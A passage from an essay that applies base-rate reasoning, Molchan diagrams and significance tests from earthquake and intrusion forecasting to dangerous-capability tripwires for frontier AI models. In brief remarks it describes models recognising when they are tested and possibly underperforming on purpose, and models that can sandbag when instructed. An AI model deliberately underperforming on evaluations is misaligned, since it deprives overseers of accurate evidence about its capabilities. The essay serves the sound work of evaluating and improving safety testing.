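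He then considers software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. His hypothetical network produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, precision falls from about 66% to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even if it misses no intrusions.

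When events are rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the miss rate. For the invented tripwire at a base rate of 1%, eliminating every miss would raise precision from 3.9% to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 7.5%.

Axelsson's 2% detector would look superb on a Molchan diagram. It misses nothing and has an alarm rate of about 0.1%, which puts it almost at the origin, with a probability gain of roughly 980. You need the base rate to see that 98% of its alarms are false.

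Axelsson worried that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

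This part of the argument applies only loosely to AI. A developer that tests 15 models a year with a false-positive rate of 20% can expect at most three false alarms, few enough to investigate each one properly. The burden comes from the precautions each alarm triggers. Whether a 4% chance that the model is dangerous justifies them depends on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do.

### What it means when no alarm sounds

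A developer also needs to know how far to trust a model that the tripwire did not flag. The chance that such a model is dangerous is

πν/(1 − τ)

The top of the fraction is the share of all models that were dangerous but raised no alarm, and the bottom is the share that raised no alarm. In the invented data, 13 models raised no alarm and one of them was dangerous, which gives 8%.

On Axelsson's network, a record that raises no alarm is nearly always harmless, however poor the detector. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.998% of records correctly. He calls this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse". A developer could commit this fallacy by citing years of unflagged and harmless releases as proof that its tests work. If hardly any of those models were dangerous, tests that could not detect danger would have produced the same record.

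At a base rate of 60%, the chance that a model is dangerous despite raising no alarm rises to 27%, and reducing the miss rate becomes the priority. Halving the miss rate would cut that chance to 16%, while eliminating every false alarm would only cut it to 23%. Google DeepMind's argument that a low score shows a model needs no special precautions is therefore much weaker when most models of its generation are dangerous, even if the test is just as accurate.

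### The base rate rises as models improve

Axelsson didn't expect the base rate of intrusions to rise, because faster computers would produce more log records and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly. He added that a network would have a serious problem if intrusions reached 30% of its activity.

A rise on that scale is a realistic prospect for AI models, because an event is defined as a fixed level of ability and models keep improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that models first beat biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions in 2024, and that by late 2025 the best exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. Average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. An increase in models with high test scores doesn't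 prove an equal increase in dangerous models, but it would be surprising if gains this large across several fields had left the base rate unchanged.

The newest models are evidence that the base rate of dangerous capability may approach 100% among a developer's top models. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If OpenAI is right, the base rate for that capability in this pair is 100%. Any cyber alarm on them is then correct, even one from a worthless test, and there is no harmless model on which to measure a false-positive rate. OpenAI also found that Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not, so the pair's base rate for that capability is 50%. Base rates therefore have to be calculated separately for each capability.

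Seismologists face a milder version of this problem. Gertsik and colleagues list stationarity first among the assumptions behind earthquake forecasting, meaning that the relationship between warning signs and earthquakes doesn't change over time. Without it, past alarms and earthquakes would be no guide to future ones. They concede that it holds only approximately, because the movement of tectonic plates alters the system, and that forecasts become much less reliable when the system shifts from one regime to another. Plate movement takes a very long time to change the system, whereas AI developers release a new generation of models within months.

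Suppose the developer in the invented example measured its tripwire when 25% of models were dangerous and still uses those figures when 60% are. It believes 57% of its alarms are right, but 86% are. It also believes an unflagged model has an 8% chance of being dangerous, but the chance is actually 27%. Both mistakes make the developer less careful than it should be, because it doubts correct alarms and trusts models it should check again.

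If the error rates have stayed the same, the developer can correct for this without waiting for a new reference study. Rearranging the identity for the alarm rate gives

π = (τ − *f*)/(1 − ν − *f*)

An alarm rate that has risen from 0.35 to 0.56 then implies a base rate of 0.36/0.60, or 60%. But we can't tell from the alarm rate alone whether the base rate or the false-positive rate has risen. If the base rate were still 25% and the false-positive rate had gone up from 20% to 48%, the alarm rate would also be 0.56, and only 36% of alarms would be right.

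### Which models to count

The base rate also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, defines frontier models as those that were in the top five by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) when they were released. The compute needed to make the top five rises as developers train bigger models. Epoch AI also defines large-scale models, using a fixed threshold of more than 10²³ training operations.

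The number of models counted depends heavily on whether the compute threshold is fixed or relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year.

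Among models near the frontier, the base rate of dangerous models can climb quickly towards 100%, because new frontier models keep getting more capable while the definition of danger stays fixed. Among all releases, the base rate is lower and rises later, because many of them are weaker models. The delay may be short, since AISI puts openly available models only four to eight months behind proprietary ones.

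The next table shows the effect on a tripwire. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year. Ten of them are dangerous, all among the 15 largest. The tripwire flags eight of the ten dangerous models and one of the five harmless models in that top group. The miss rate is therefore 20% in every row.

| Models counted (invented data) | Base rate | Alarms | Alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
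| The 15 largest | 67% | 9 | 0.60 | 89% |
| All 200, if the tripwire flags 37 of the 185 smaller models | 5% | 46 | 0.23 | 17% |
| All 200, if it flags two of the 185 | 5% | 11 | 0.055 | 73% |

The second row assumes that small models raise false alarms as often as large harmless ones. The third is more realistic, because most small models score far below the threshold. In that row, precision falls only from 89% to 73%, even though the base rate drops from 67% to 5%. The gap below the diagonal grows from 0.20 to 0.745, with no change to the test. A developer can therefore make its tripwire look far better on a Molchan diagram by including many models that nobody suspected were dangerous. Developers who publish a curve should state which models it covers, and ideally show those close to the frontier separately.

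### Whether error rates carry over to new models

So far, every calculation with a changed base rate has assumed that ν and *f* stay the same. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different kind of alarm, gives reason to doubt this. It presents a monitor for AI agents that operate a desktop computer. As the agent works, the monitor adds up signs of trouble, such as long runs, phrases like "try again" and screens that stop changing, and sounds an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The events here are failed tasks, such as an unfinished spreadsheet, not dangerous capabilities.

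They set the threshold using only successful runs, to keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the monitor flagged 6.6% of the 290 successful runs and caught 42% of the 71 failures. They repeated the procedure 200 times, each time holding back some successful runs for checking. The false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% and exceeded the limit in only 4.5% of the repeats, so the threshold worked as intended for this agent.

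Kumar and colleagues then applied the same monitor to runs in which a stronger model did the agent's planning. The monitor still ranked failures above successes more often than not, with an AUC of 0.717, down from 0.828 with the original planner. The change affected the threshold much more, tripling its false-positive rate.

A change in scores can make a threshold much less useful without changing how models rank. If every model in a new generation scores ten points higher, the order and the Molchan curve stay the same, but a threshold fixed at the old score flags more models and sits further right on the curve. If the invented tripwire's false-positive rate tripled to 60%, with a base rate of 25% and no change in misses, its precision would fall from 57% to 31%.

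Kumar and colleagues also ran a weaker agent on the same 361 tasks, and it failed 248 of them. If the original monitor had kept its error rates, the higher base rate alone would have raised its precision from 61% to 93%. More than half of the runs without an alarm would also have failed, compared with 13% for the first agent. The error rates would probably have changed too, because the two agents failed in different ways. The weaker one tended to repeat itself until it ran out of steps, while the stronger one often stopped early and claimed success. When Kumar and colleagues refitted their combined score to the weaker agent, it predicted failure slightly less well than run length and the amount of text produced.

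This is one study with one benchmark and 71 failures by its main agent. The stronger planner also appears to have been run on tasks that the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the change. A capability test measures how well a model performs a task, and that measure may carry over between model generations better than signs of an agent's confusion do.

AISI's results give a more direct reason to expect the error rates of capability tests to drift. The models of 2025 far outscored experts on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. Suppose a developer had set a tripwire at the experts' score to detect models that could do the whole design. The models of 2022 scored below the experts, so they would have raised no false alarms. By 2025, the tripwire would have flagged the leading models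 even though they still lacked the ability.

The miss rate could also rise over time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and worries that it may be underperforming on purpose. A small drop in scores is weak evidence of that. In 2025, AISI found that models could underperform when told to, but saw no sign that they did so unprompted.

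Developers also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If an update changes which models count as events, error rates measured under the old definition no longer apply.

Kumar and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold for each new agent, using its successful runs. Doing the same for a capability tripwire would require a set of new models already known to be harmless. A laboratory whose newest models may all be dangerous has no such set, and if it used older models instead, it would have to assume that their scores still resemble those of new ones.

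## Where should the threshold be set?

A Molchan curve shows which combinations of misses and alarms a test can achieve, but choosing among them requires judging how bad a miss is compared with an alarm. In *Predictability of large future changes in major financial indices*, Sornette and Zhou's alarm for stock-market crashes covered 13% of the trading days between 1902 and 2003 when the cut-off on their alarm index was 0.2, and 4.7% when it was 0.4. Which cut-off suits an investor depends on how much a needless sale costs compared with a crash.

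Molchan treats the choice as a problem of minimising expected loss, and his solution carries over to tripwires with few changes.

### The best threshold for given costs

Let *a* now stand for the loss from missing an event and *b* for the cost of one alarm (the two-by-two table used these letters for counts). The expected loss per unit is

*a*πν + *b*τ

Missed events make up a share πν of all units, so the first term is the loss from misses. The second term adds *b* for every alarm, because the precautions cause the same loss whether the alarm is right or wrong. Molchan and Keilis-Borok use the same formula for earthquakes, with the rate of earthquakes in place of π and the loss from keeping an alarm on in place of *b*.

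Suppose a model's score implies a probability *p* that the model is dangerous. The average loss is *pa* if the developer leaves it unflagged and *b* if the developer flags it, so the developer should flag it when *p* is at least *b*/*a*. If a miss is ten times as bad as an alarm, the developer should flag any model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. Molchan and Keilis-Borok prove that, with this kind of loss, no other rule based on the same information does better in the long run.

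On the diagram, all points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line of slope −*b*/(*a*π), and lines nearer the origin mean smaller losses. The best threshold is therefore where a line with this slope, moved up from the origin, first touches the curve. The probability rule gives the same answer, because the curve's steepness times the base rate is the fraction of additional alarms that would be right, and that fraction passes through *b*/*a* at the point of contact.

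The next table applies this to the 20 invented models, whose events rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 12th. It gives the total loss over all 20, measured in alarms (so *b* = 1).

| *a*/*b* (invented data) | Slope of line | Flag none | Top 4 | Top 7 | Top 12 | Flag all | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1.6 | 12.5 | 9 | 9.5 | 12 | 20 | Top 4 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 20 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 20 | Top 7 |
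| 10 | −0.4 | 50 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 20 | Top 12 |

Going from the top four to the top seven adds three alarms and catches one more event, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than three times as bad as an alarm. Going on to the top 12 adds five alarms and catches one more event, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than five times as bad. Any *a*/*b* between 3 and 5 leads to the same seven alarms, so a developer doesn't need an exact figure.

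In this example, though, underestimating the harm of a miss is worse than overestimating it. If the true ratio is 10 and the developer assumes 2.5, it loses 24 instead of 12. If the true ratio is 2.5 and it assumes 10, it loses 12 instead of 9.

Researchers sometimes avoid the question by minimising ν + τ, the sum of the miss rate and the alarm rate, which Molchan and Keilis-Borok list as a typical goal at the research stage. This is the same as choosing the threshold with the largest gap below the diagonal, so it also fixes how heavily misses are weighted against alarms. One miss counts as 1/π alarms, where π is the base rate, so at a base rate of 1% it counts as 100.

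The formula also assumes that an alarm prevents the whole loss. If the safeguards prevent only half of it, flagging a dangerous model saves *a*/2, and the probability needed to justify an alarm doubles. Better safeguards therefore justify a lower threshold.

### How the base rate moves the best threshold

The same score implies a smaller chance of danger when dangerous models are rarer. Suppose one miss is as bad as ten alarms, and the base rate falls from 25% to 5% while the miss rate and false-positive rate at each cut-off stay the same. Each cut-off below is a fixed score, named after how many of the original 20 models it flagged.

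| Cut-off (invented data, *a*/*b* = 10) | Loss per 100 models, base rate 25% | Loss per 100 models, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag none | 250 | 50 |
| Top 4 | 120 | 29 |
| Top 7 | 85 | 33 |
| Top 12 | 60 | 49 |
| Flag all | 100 | 100 |

The best threshold changes from the top-12 cut-off to the top-4 cut-off. A developer that kept the top-12 cut-off would do barely better than one with no tripwire, because it would raise 44 false alarms per 100 models to catch five dangerous ones.

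For frontier AI models, the base rate is more likely to rise than fall, which lowers the best threshold. If a miss is as bad as four alarms, the best cut-off is the top 7 at a base rate of 25% and the top 12 at 60%. At 60%, even flagging every model would be slightly better than keeping the top-7 cut-off. If a developer never updates its threshold, the threshold will therefore tend to become too high as its models improve.

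### Putting a figure on a miss

An event here is a capability, so *a* is the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a dangerous model released without an alarm leads to one. Anterola and colleagues point to two laws that could be a basis for the damage figure, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

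Suppose an unflagged dangerous model has a one in 100 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and an alarm costs $1 million (these figures are invented). Then *a*, the expected damage from a miss, is $10 million, and the developer should flag any model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the damage would be $100 billion, *a* is $1 billion and the threshold drops to 0.1%. The threshold is most sensitive to the inputs that are hardest to estimate, which may be one reason companies seldom state them.

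*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The paper adds that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses.

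We can infer this implicit tolerance from the curve. Molchan and Keilis-Borok show that every point on an optimal curve is the best choice for some loss function. A developer that flags the top seven of the invented models is acting as if a miss were three to five times as bad as an alarm. If the capability could contribute to thousands of deaths, that ratio looks far too low, and an outsider who had the curve could say so. The inference assumes that the developer knew the shape of the curve when it set the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold may reflect ignorance of the test's errors rather than a tolerance for risk.

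### What an alarm costs

Developers have measured the drawbacks of filtering what a model says better than any others. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer might turn on similar filters after an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that refusing harmless questions frustrates users.

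Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that uses much less compute. A light check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. When they ran the system silently alongside live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of conversations. That rate would mean about 500 refusals per million conversations instead of 3,800.

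Cunningham and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for filtering by a factor of more than 40, compared with an intermediate design that needed about 50% more than the original filters. If the original overhead was 23.7%, the new overhead would be roughly 1%. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running a model (an invented figure) would then spend about $9 million a year on filtering instead of $237 million.

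When *b* falls, an alarm is worth raising at a lower probability. In the invented data, cutting the cost of an alarm by 60% would raise *a*/*b* from 4 to 10 and move the best choice from seven alarms to 12. Developers should therefore reconsider their thresholds when safeguards become cheaper, even if the models and tests have not changed.

Filtering is only part of the cost. An alarm may delay a release, which loses the developer revenue and deprives users of the model's benefits. It may also restrict access, including for people who would use the model to find and fix software flaws. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that developers have a lot to lose from delay because being first to market brings a large advantage. For such a company, a few weeks' delay could easily cost more than the filters. Neither set of classifier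 figures includes delay, restricted access or the trust that staff lose after repeated false alarms, so they give a lower limit for *b*.

Alarms also cause more disruption for some models than for others. Molchan lets the disruption from an alarm vary by region, and the best rule then gives each region its own threshold. By the same reasoning, a developer should flag a specialised model with few users at a lower probability of danger than a general assistant used by millions, if a miss would be equally harmful for both. Molchan also suggests weighting alarms by population when their social and economic effects matter. A developer could weight each flagged model by its number of users, so that the diagram's horizontal axis reflected the disruption from alarms.

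### Very low thresholds, and alarms that nobody obeys

If a missed event could lead to a catastrophe, *b*/*a* is close to zero and the rule is to flag almost everything. Stelling and colleagues support erring in this direction by including safety margins in thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They note that aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, and that irreversible harm would leave AI developers no chance to do the same.

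Taken to its limit, this argument makes the tripwire redundant. If even a 0.1% chance of danger justifies precautions, the developer needs very strong evidence to exempt any model, and the eight harmless models at the bottom of the invented list don't provide nearly enough. Applying the precautions to every model would be simpler. This is sensible for precautions that impose little burden, and companies already do some of it. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safety and security measures as a standard part of development, before a model reaches any critical level.

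When precautions are expensive, the usual reply is that people stop obeying an alarm that is always on. Bova and colleagues describe how this could happen at an AI company. Staff under a tight deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives, then try to justify the dismissal. They may even design new tests to support it, which would corrupt the evidence as well as delay the response.

The expected loss can include this effect. Suppose a miss is as bad as ten alarms, and the developer's staff act on every alarm if at least half are right but otherwise ignore half of them at random. With the top seven models flagged, 57% of alarms are right and the loss is 17, as before. With the top 12 flagged, only 42% are right, so on average the staff act on six alarms and miss 2.5 events, for a loss of 31. The best choice is now to flag seven models instead of 12.

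If staff ignore half the alarms at random, the tripwire moves from (0.60, 0) to (0.30, 0.50) on the diagram, halfway to the upper left corner. Raising the test's threshold to get the same alarm rate would have missed 40% of events instead of 50%, because a higher threshold uses the scores to decide which alarms to drop, while ignoring alarms at random discards that information.

I doubt this is a decisive argument for high thresholds, because a developer can also make its first response less burdensome.

 

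Suppose a miss counts as 4, full precautions for one model count as 1, and a deep dive counts as 0.2, with lower totals being better. Each alarm first triggers a deep dive, and only the models it confirms as dangerous get the precautions. If the deep dive makes no mistakes, flagging the top 12 models adds up to 2.4 for the deep dives and 5 for the precautions, a total of 7.4, compared with 11 for the best single-stage tripwire. If the deep dive wrongly cleared one of the five dangerous models, the total would be 10.4, which is still below 11.

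Cunningham and colleagues relied on the same principle. In an earlier two-stage version of their filters, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic. That rate would have been intolerable if all flagged traffic had been refused, but it was only sent to a second check.

### When losses don't add up

Under the formula *a*πν + *b*τ, the tenth alarm adds as much loss as the first, and two misses are exactly twice as bad as one. Some departures from this are harmless. For example, if a small safety team finds each additional alarm harder to handle than the last, the lines of equal loss become curves. Molchan shows that the best point is still where one of these curves touches the Molchan curve, provided the set of points below any given loss is convex (has no dents). The slope at the point of contact then replaces −*b*/(*a*π).

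Other departures break the rule. Suppose the first miss does all the damage, because a second freely available dangerous model adds no harm. Flagging the top seven of the invented models would then be worse than flagging none, since the developer would raise seven alarms and still suffer the full loss from the event it missed. The only choices worth considering are to catch all five events with 12 alarms or to raise no alarms. Here the set of points below a given loss does have a dent, so Molchan's result doesn't apply.

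Turning precautions on and off can also cost money. Suppose a developer releases three models in a row, with 12%, 8% and 12% chances of being dangerous, and a miss is as bad as ten alarms. The simple rule requires precautions when the chance is at least 10%, so the developer would apply them to the first model, drop them for the second and restore them for the third. Dropping them saves one alarm but adds an expected loss equal to 0.8 alarms, so the net saving is 0.2. If dismantling and rebuilding the safeguards costs the equivalent of 0.3 alarms, the developer should leave them in place.

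Molchan and Keilis-Borok consider it reasonable to penalize each switch in alarm status to avoid crying wolf. The penalty makes the problem much harder, because the best decision for one interval may no longer be best overall. The forecaster has to solve a Bellman-type equation, which values each decision by its immediate loss plus its effect on all later losses. The Molchan diagram is then no longer enough to identify the best strategy, since two tripwires with the same miss rate and alarm rate can differ in how often they switch.

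Once AI developers have built safeguards, switching costs are mostly a reason to keep them on. These costs also make the first alarm a bigger commitment than the formula accounts for, because much of the first alarm's cost goes into building safeguards that can be reused for later models.

### Leaving time to respond

An alarm that sounds once a model is already dangerous may be too late if the safeguards take months to build. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore planned "early warning evaluations", run often enough to catch a model before it reaches a critical capability level. Its alert thresholds flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the alert threshold.

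The buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level must cover how much scores could rise before safeguards are ready. Suppose scores rise by two points a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take four months to prepare. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold on one test, and the developer learns that it has crossed the threshold only at the next test, three months later. Preparing safeguards takes another four months, by which time scores will have risen by 14 points, so the alert threshold should be at least 14 points below the critical level. If scores rise twice as fast, the buffer must grow to 28 points, unless the developer tests more often or prepares safeguards in advance.

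A lower threshold brings more alarms, many of them on models that don't yet have the capability. Whether these count as false alarms depends on the definition of an event. If the alert threshold is meant to warn that a critical level is near, an event should be a model whose successor reaches that level before safeguards could be ready. Counting only models that are already dangerous would treat correct early warnings as false alarms.

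The buffer calculation assumes that the test measures capability accurately. Bova and colleagues model what happens when it doesn't. They place all levels of danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity *r*(*u*) at each level *u*. Sensitivity is the rate at which tests at that level detect a system that has reached it. If the threshold is at *y*\* and the system's true level is *y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

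exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

This comes from dividing the distance between the threshold and the true level into many short steps. In each step, the tests have a small chance of detecting the system, equal to the sensitivity times the length of the step. They miss the crossing only if they fail at every step, and multiplying those chances of failure gives the exponential.

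Suppose sensitivity is constant at 0.5 per unit of danger. A system 2 units past the threshold then escapes detection with probability e⁻¹, or 37%, and a system 6 units past escapes with probability e⁻³, or 5%. A system exactly at the threshold is always missed, so some delay is unavoidable under this model.

The formula also shows that, to keep the chance of a miss at ν when a system reaches the critical level, the alert threshold must be ln(1/ν)/*r* units below that level. For a 5% chance of a miss, the buffer is 6 units if the test's sensitivity *r* is 0.5, but only 1.5 units if it is 2. Investing in better tests can therefore replace much of the buffer.

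Sensitivity matters most just above the threshold. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and sensitivity is low but constant, so the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. When they reduced sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources to build harder tests, that chance rose to about 40%. When they moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, the chance exceeded 80%, even for a developer whose lower-level tests were four times as sensitive. A developer should therefore be wary of setting a threshold near the limit of what its tests can measure.

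These figures are probably optimistic, because multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that poor elicitation makes a system fail every test. The chance of missing a system 6 units past the threshold then rises from 5% to about 14%, and adding more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 10%.

Bova and colleagues also assume that a system always fails tests for levels of danger it hasn't reached, which rules out false alarms. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and say that relaxing it would be a useful extension. Their model gives a miss rate for each threshold but no alarm rate, so it supplies only one of the two coordinates of a Molchan diagram. A developer can use it to work out how much protection a buffer adds, but not how many unnecessary alarms the buffer would cause.

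### Fixing the miss rate in advance

A developer that can't put a price on a miss could instead decide what miss rate it will tolerate and choose the threshold to match. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a method that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their monitor follows a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take *n* outputs already known to be unsafe, count how many each candidate threshold would miss, and choose the one that flags least while satisfying

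(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the monitor misses the next unsafe output. With it, the miss rate on new outputs, averaged over possible sets of labelled examples, stays within the target. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate within the target for all but a chosen small fraction of such sets.

One test of the method used answers to mathematics problems, where an "unsafe" output was a wrong answer. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but false alarms were frequent when that level was low. They were more frequent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%.

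In that experiment, an automatic grader could label each answer by comparing it with the correct one, but each label for a capability tripwire requires a reference study. The 20 invented models include five events, so the formula gives 1/6, or 17%, for flagging the top 12, with no misses, and 2/6, or 33%, for flagging the top seven, with one miss. A developer with a target of 20% would therefore have to flag the top 12, including seven harmless models. With a target of 10%, no threshold satisfies the formula, so the developer would have to flag every model. It would need at least nine known events to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%, 19 to guarantee 5% and 99 to guarantee 1%.

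Even 99 events would be enough only if future dangerous models resembled the ones in the sample, which is doubtful across generations of models. Counting several versions of each dangerous model would satisfy the formula sooner, but the guarantee requires independent evidence, and near-copies add little of it.

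## How much can a handful of events prove, and against what baseline?

With its threshold at the seventh of the 20 invented models, the tripwire misses one of the five dangerous models, a measured miss rate of 20%. The developer wants to know what share of future dangerous models it would miss, and five events allow only a very rough estimate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every true miss rate that could plausibly have produced the result. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If the true miss rate were 72%, five events would produce one miss or none only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.5%, they would produce at least one miss only about 2.5% of the time.

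The false-positive rate was measured on 15 harmless models, three of which triggered an alarm. Its interval is narrower but still wide, from about 4% to 48%.

Flagging the top 12 models catches every event, a measured miss rate of zero, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. A tripwire with a true miss rate of ν catches *n* independent events in a row with probability (1 − ν)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the developer needs enough events to bring that probability to 5% or less when ν is 10%. It is 5.2% for 28 events and 4.7% for 29, so the developer needs 29 events with no misses. With one miss, it needs 46.

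| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Events needed with no misses | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Schirmer and colleagues' method needed only nine events for a target of 10%, because its basic guarantee covers only the average over possible samples. A developer that happened to draw nine easy cases could have a much worse tripwire without knowing it, since catching all nine rules out only miss rates above 28%.

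A laboratory that trained two dangerous models a year would need more than 14 years to collect 29. The models would also have to be independent, and versions of the same model are not. For the foreseeable future, a claim that a tripwire misses fewer than one dangerous model in ten will have to rest mostly on something other than its track record.

### Could random alarms have done as well?

It takes less evidence to show that a tripwire beats random alarms than to pin down its miss rate. The usual test asks how often random alarms, covering the same share of units, would catch at least as many events. Zechar and Jordan use the cumulative binomial distribution for this. If each of the five events has a 0.35 chance of falling under an alarm, the probability that at least four do is

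5 × 0.35⁴ × 0.65 + 0.35⁵ = 0.054

This calculation treats the events as independent, meaning that where one falls has no effect on where the next falls. That is reasonable for earthquakes, because one earthquake doesn't reduce the space and time under alarm in which another can occur. But in a list of 20 models, each model can be an event only once. If the first event is one of the seven flagged models, only six of the other 19 are flagged, and the second event's chance of being flagged drops from 0.35 to 0.32. This makes it less likely that many events are caught by luck. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20, 476 include at least four of the seven flagged ones, which gives a probability of 0.031. This second calculation, which treats the events as sampled without replacement, is better for a fixed list of models.

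The two answers, 0.031 and 0.054, fall on either side of 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance, but the evidence is the same. A developer that announced success at the first and failure at the second would be reading too much into the limit.

Several earthquakes can also fall in the same map cell, and then a single alarm catches or misses all of them. Zechar and Jordan warn that the chances of predicting those earthquakes are not independent, so simulations have to account for this.

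A useful tripwire can also fail this test. Suppose a tripwire flags seven of 20 models and has a true miss rate of 40%, compared with 65% for random alarms. It would catch four or more of five events only about a third of the time. If it caught three, the probability of random alarms doing at least as well would be 0.21, which is too high to rule out chance.

Even a test with many more years of data can depend on one event. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis*, examined M8, an algorithm for predicting very large earthquakes worldwide. It monitors large circles along the main earthquake belts and revises its alarms every six months. In forward testing from 1992 to 2009, M8 caught 10 of the 18 earthquakes with magnitudes from 8.0 up to 8.5, at an alarm rate of 0.325. Random alarms would do that well 3.7% of the time, or 6.4% on a more cautious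 estimate of the alarm rate, 0.354. Molchan and Romashkova calculated that missing the next earthquake would raise the 6.4% figure to 9.4%, while catching it would lower the figure to 3.8%, below the 5% threshold.

### Choosing the best threshold after seeing the curve

The binomial test can be drawn as a boundary on the Molchan diagram. For each number of events caught, the boundary marks the alarm rate at which random alarms would catch at least that many 5% of the time. A point to the left of the boundary is significant at the 5% level. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* shows such boundaries at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels, drawn with Zechar and Jordan's program.

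The table gives the 5% boundary for five events, along with the chance probability at each point where the invented tripwire catches another one.

| Models flagged (invented data) | Events caught | Alarm rate τ | 5% boundary for τ | Chance probability, binomial | Chance probability, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.053 |
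| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.189 | 0.058 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.549 | 0.078 | 0.051 |

The boundary applies to one threshold that the developer fixed beforehand. Quoting the probability of the best-looking point on the whole curve overstates the evidence, because a random ordering offers many thresholds and one of them may look good by luck. Here the best point is at seven flagged models, with a probability of 0.031. But 849 of the 15,504 possible orderings contain at least one threshold that looks as good or better, so the correct probability for a threshold chosen with hindsight is 0.055.

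Molchan gives the corresponding result for earthquakes. If events are independent, the largest gap below the diagonal follows the same distribution as a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which statisticians use to compare a sample with a predicted distribution. For five events, the probability of a gap of at least 0.45 arising by chance is 0.097, compared with 0.054 from the binomial test at that point. In both calculations, choosing the point after seeing the results nearly doubles the chance probability.

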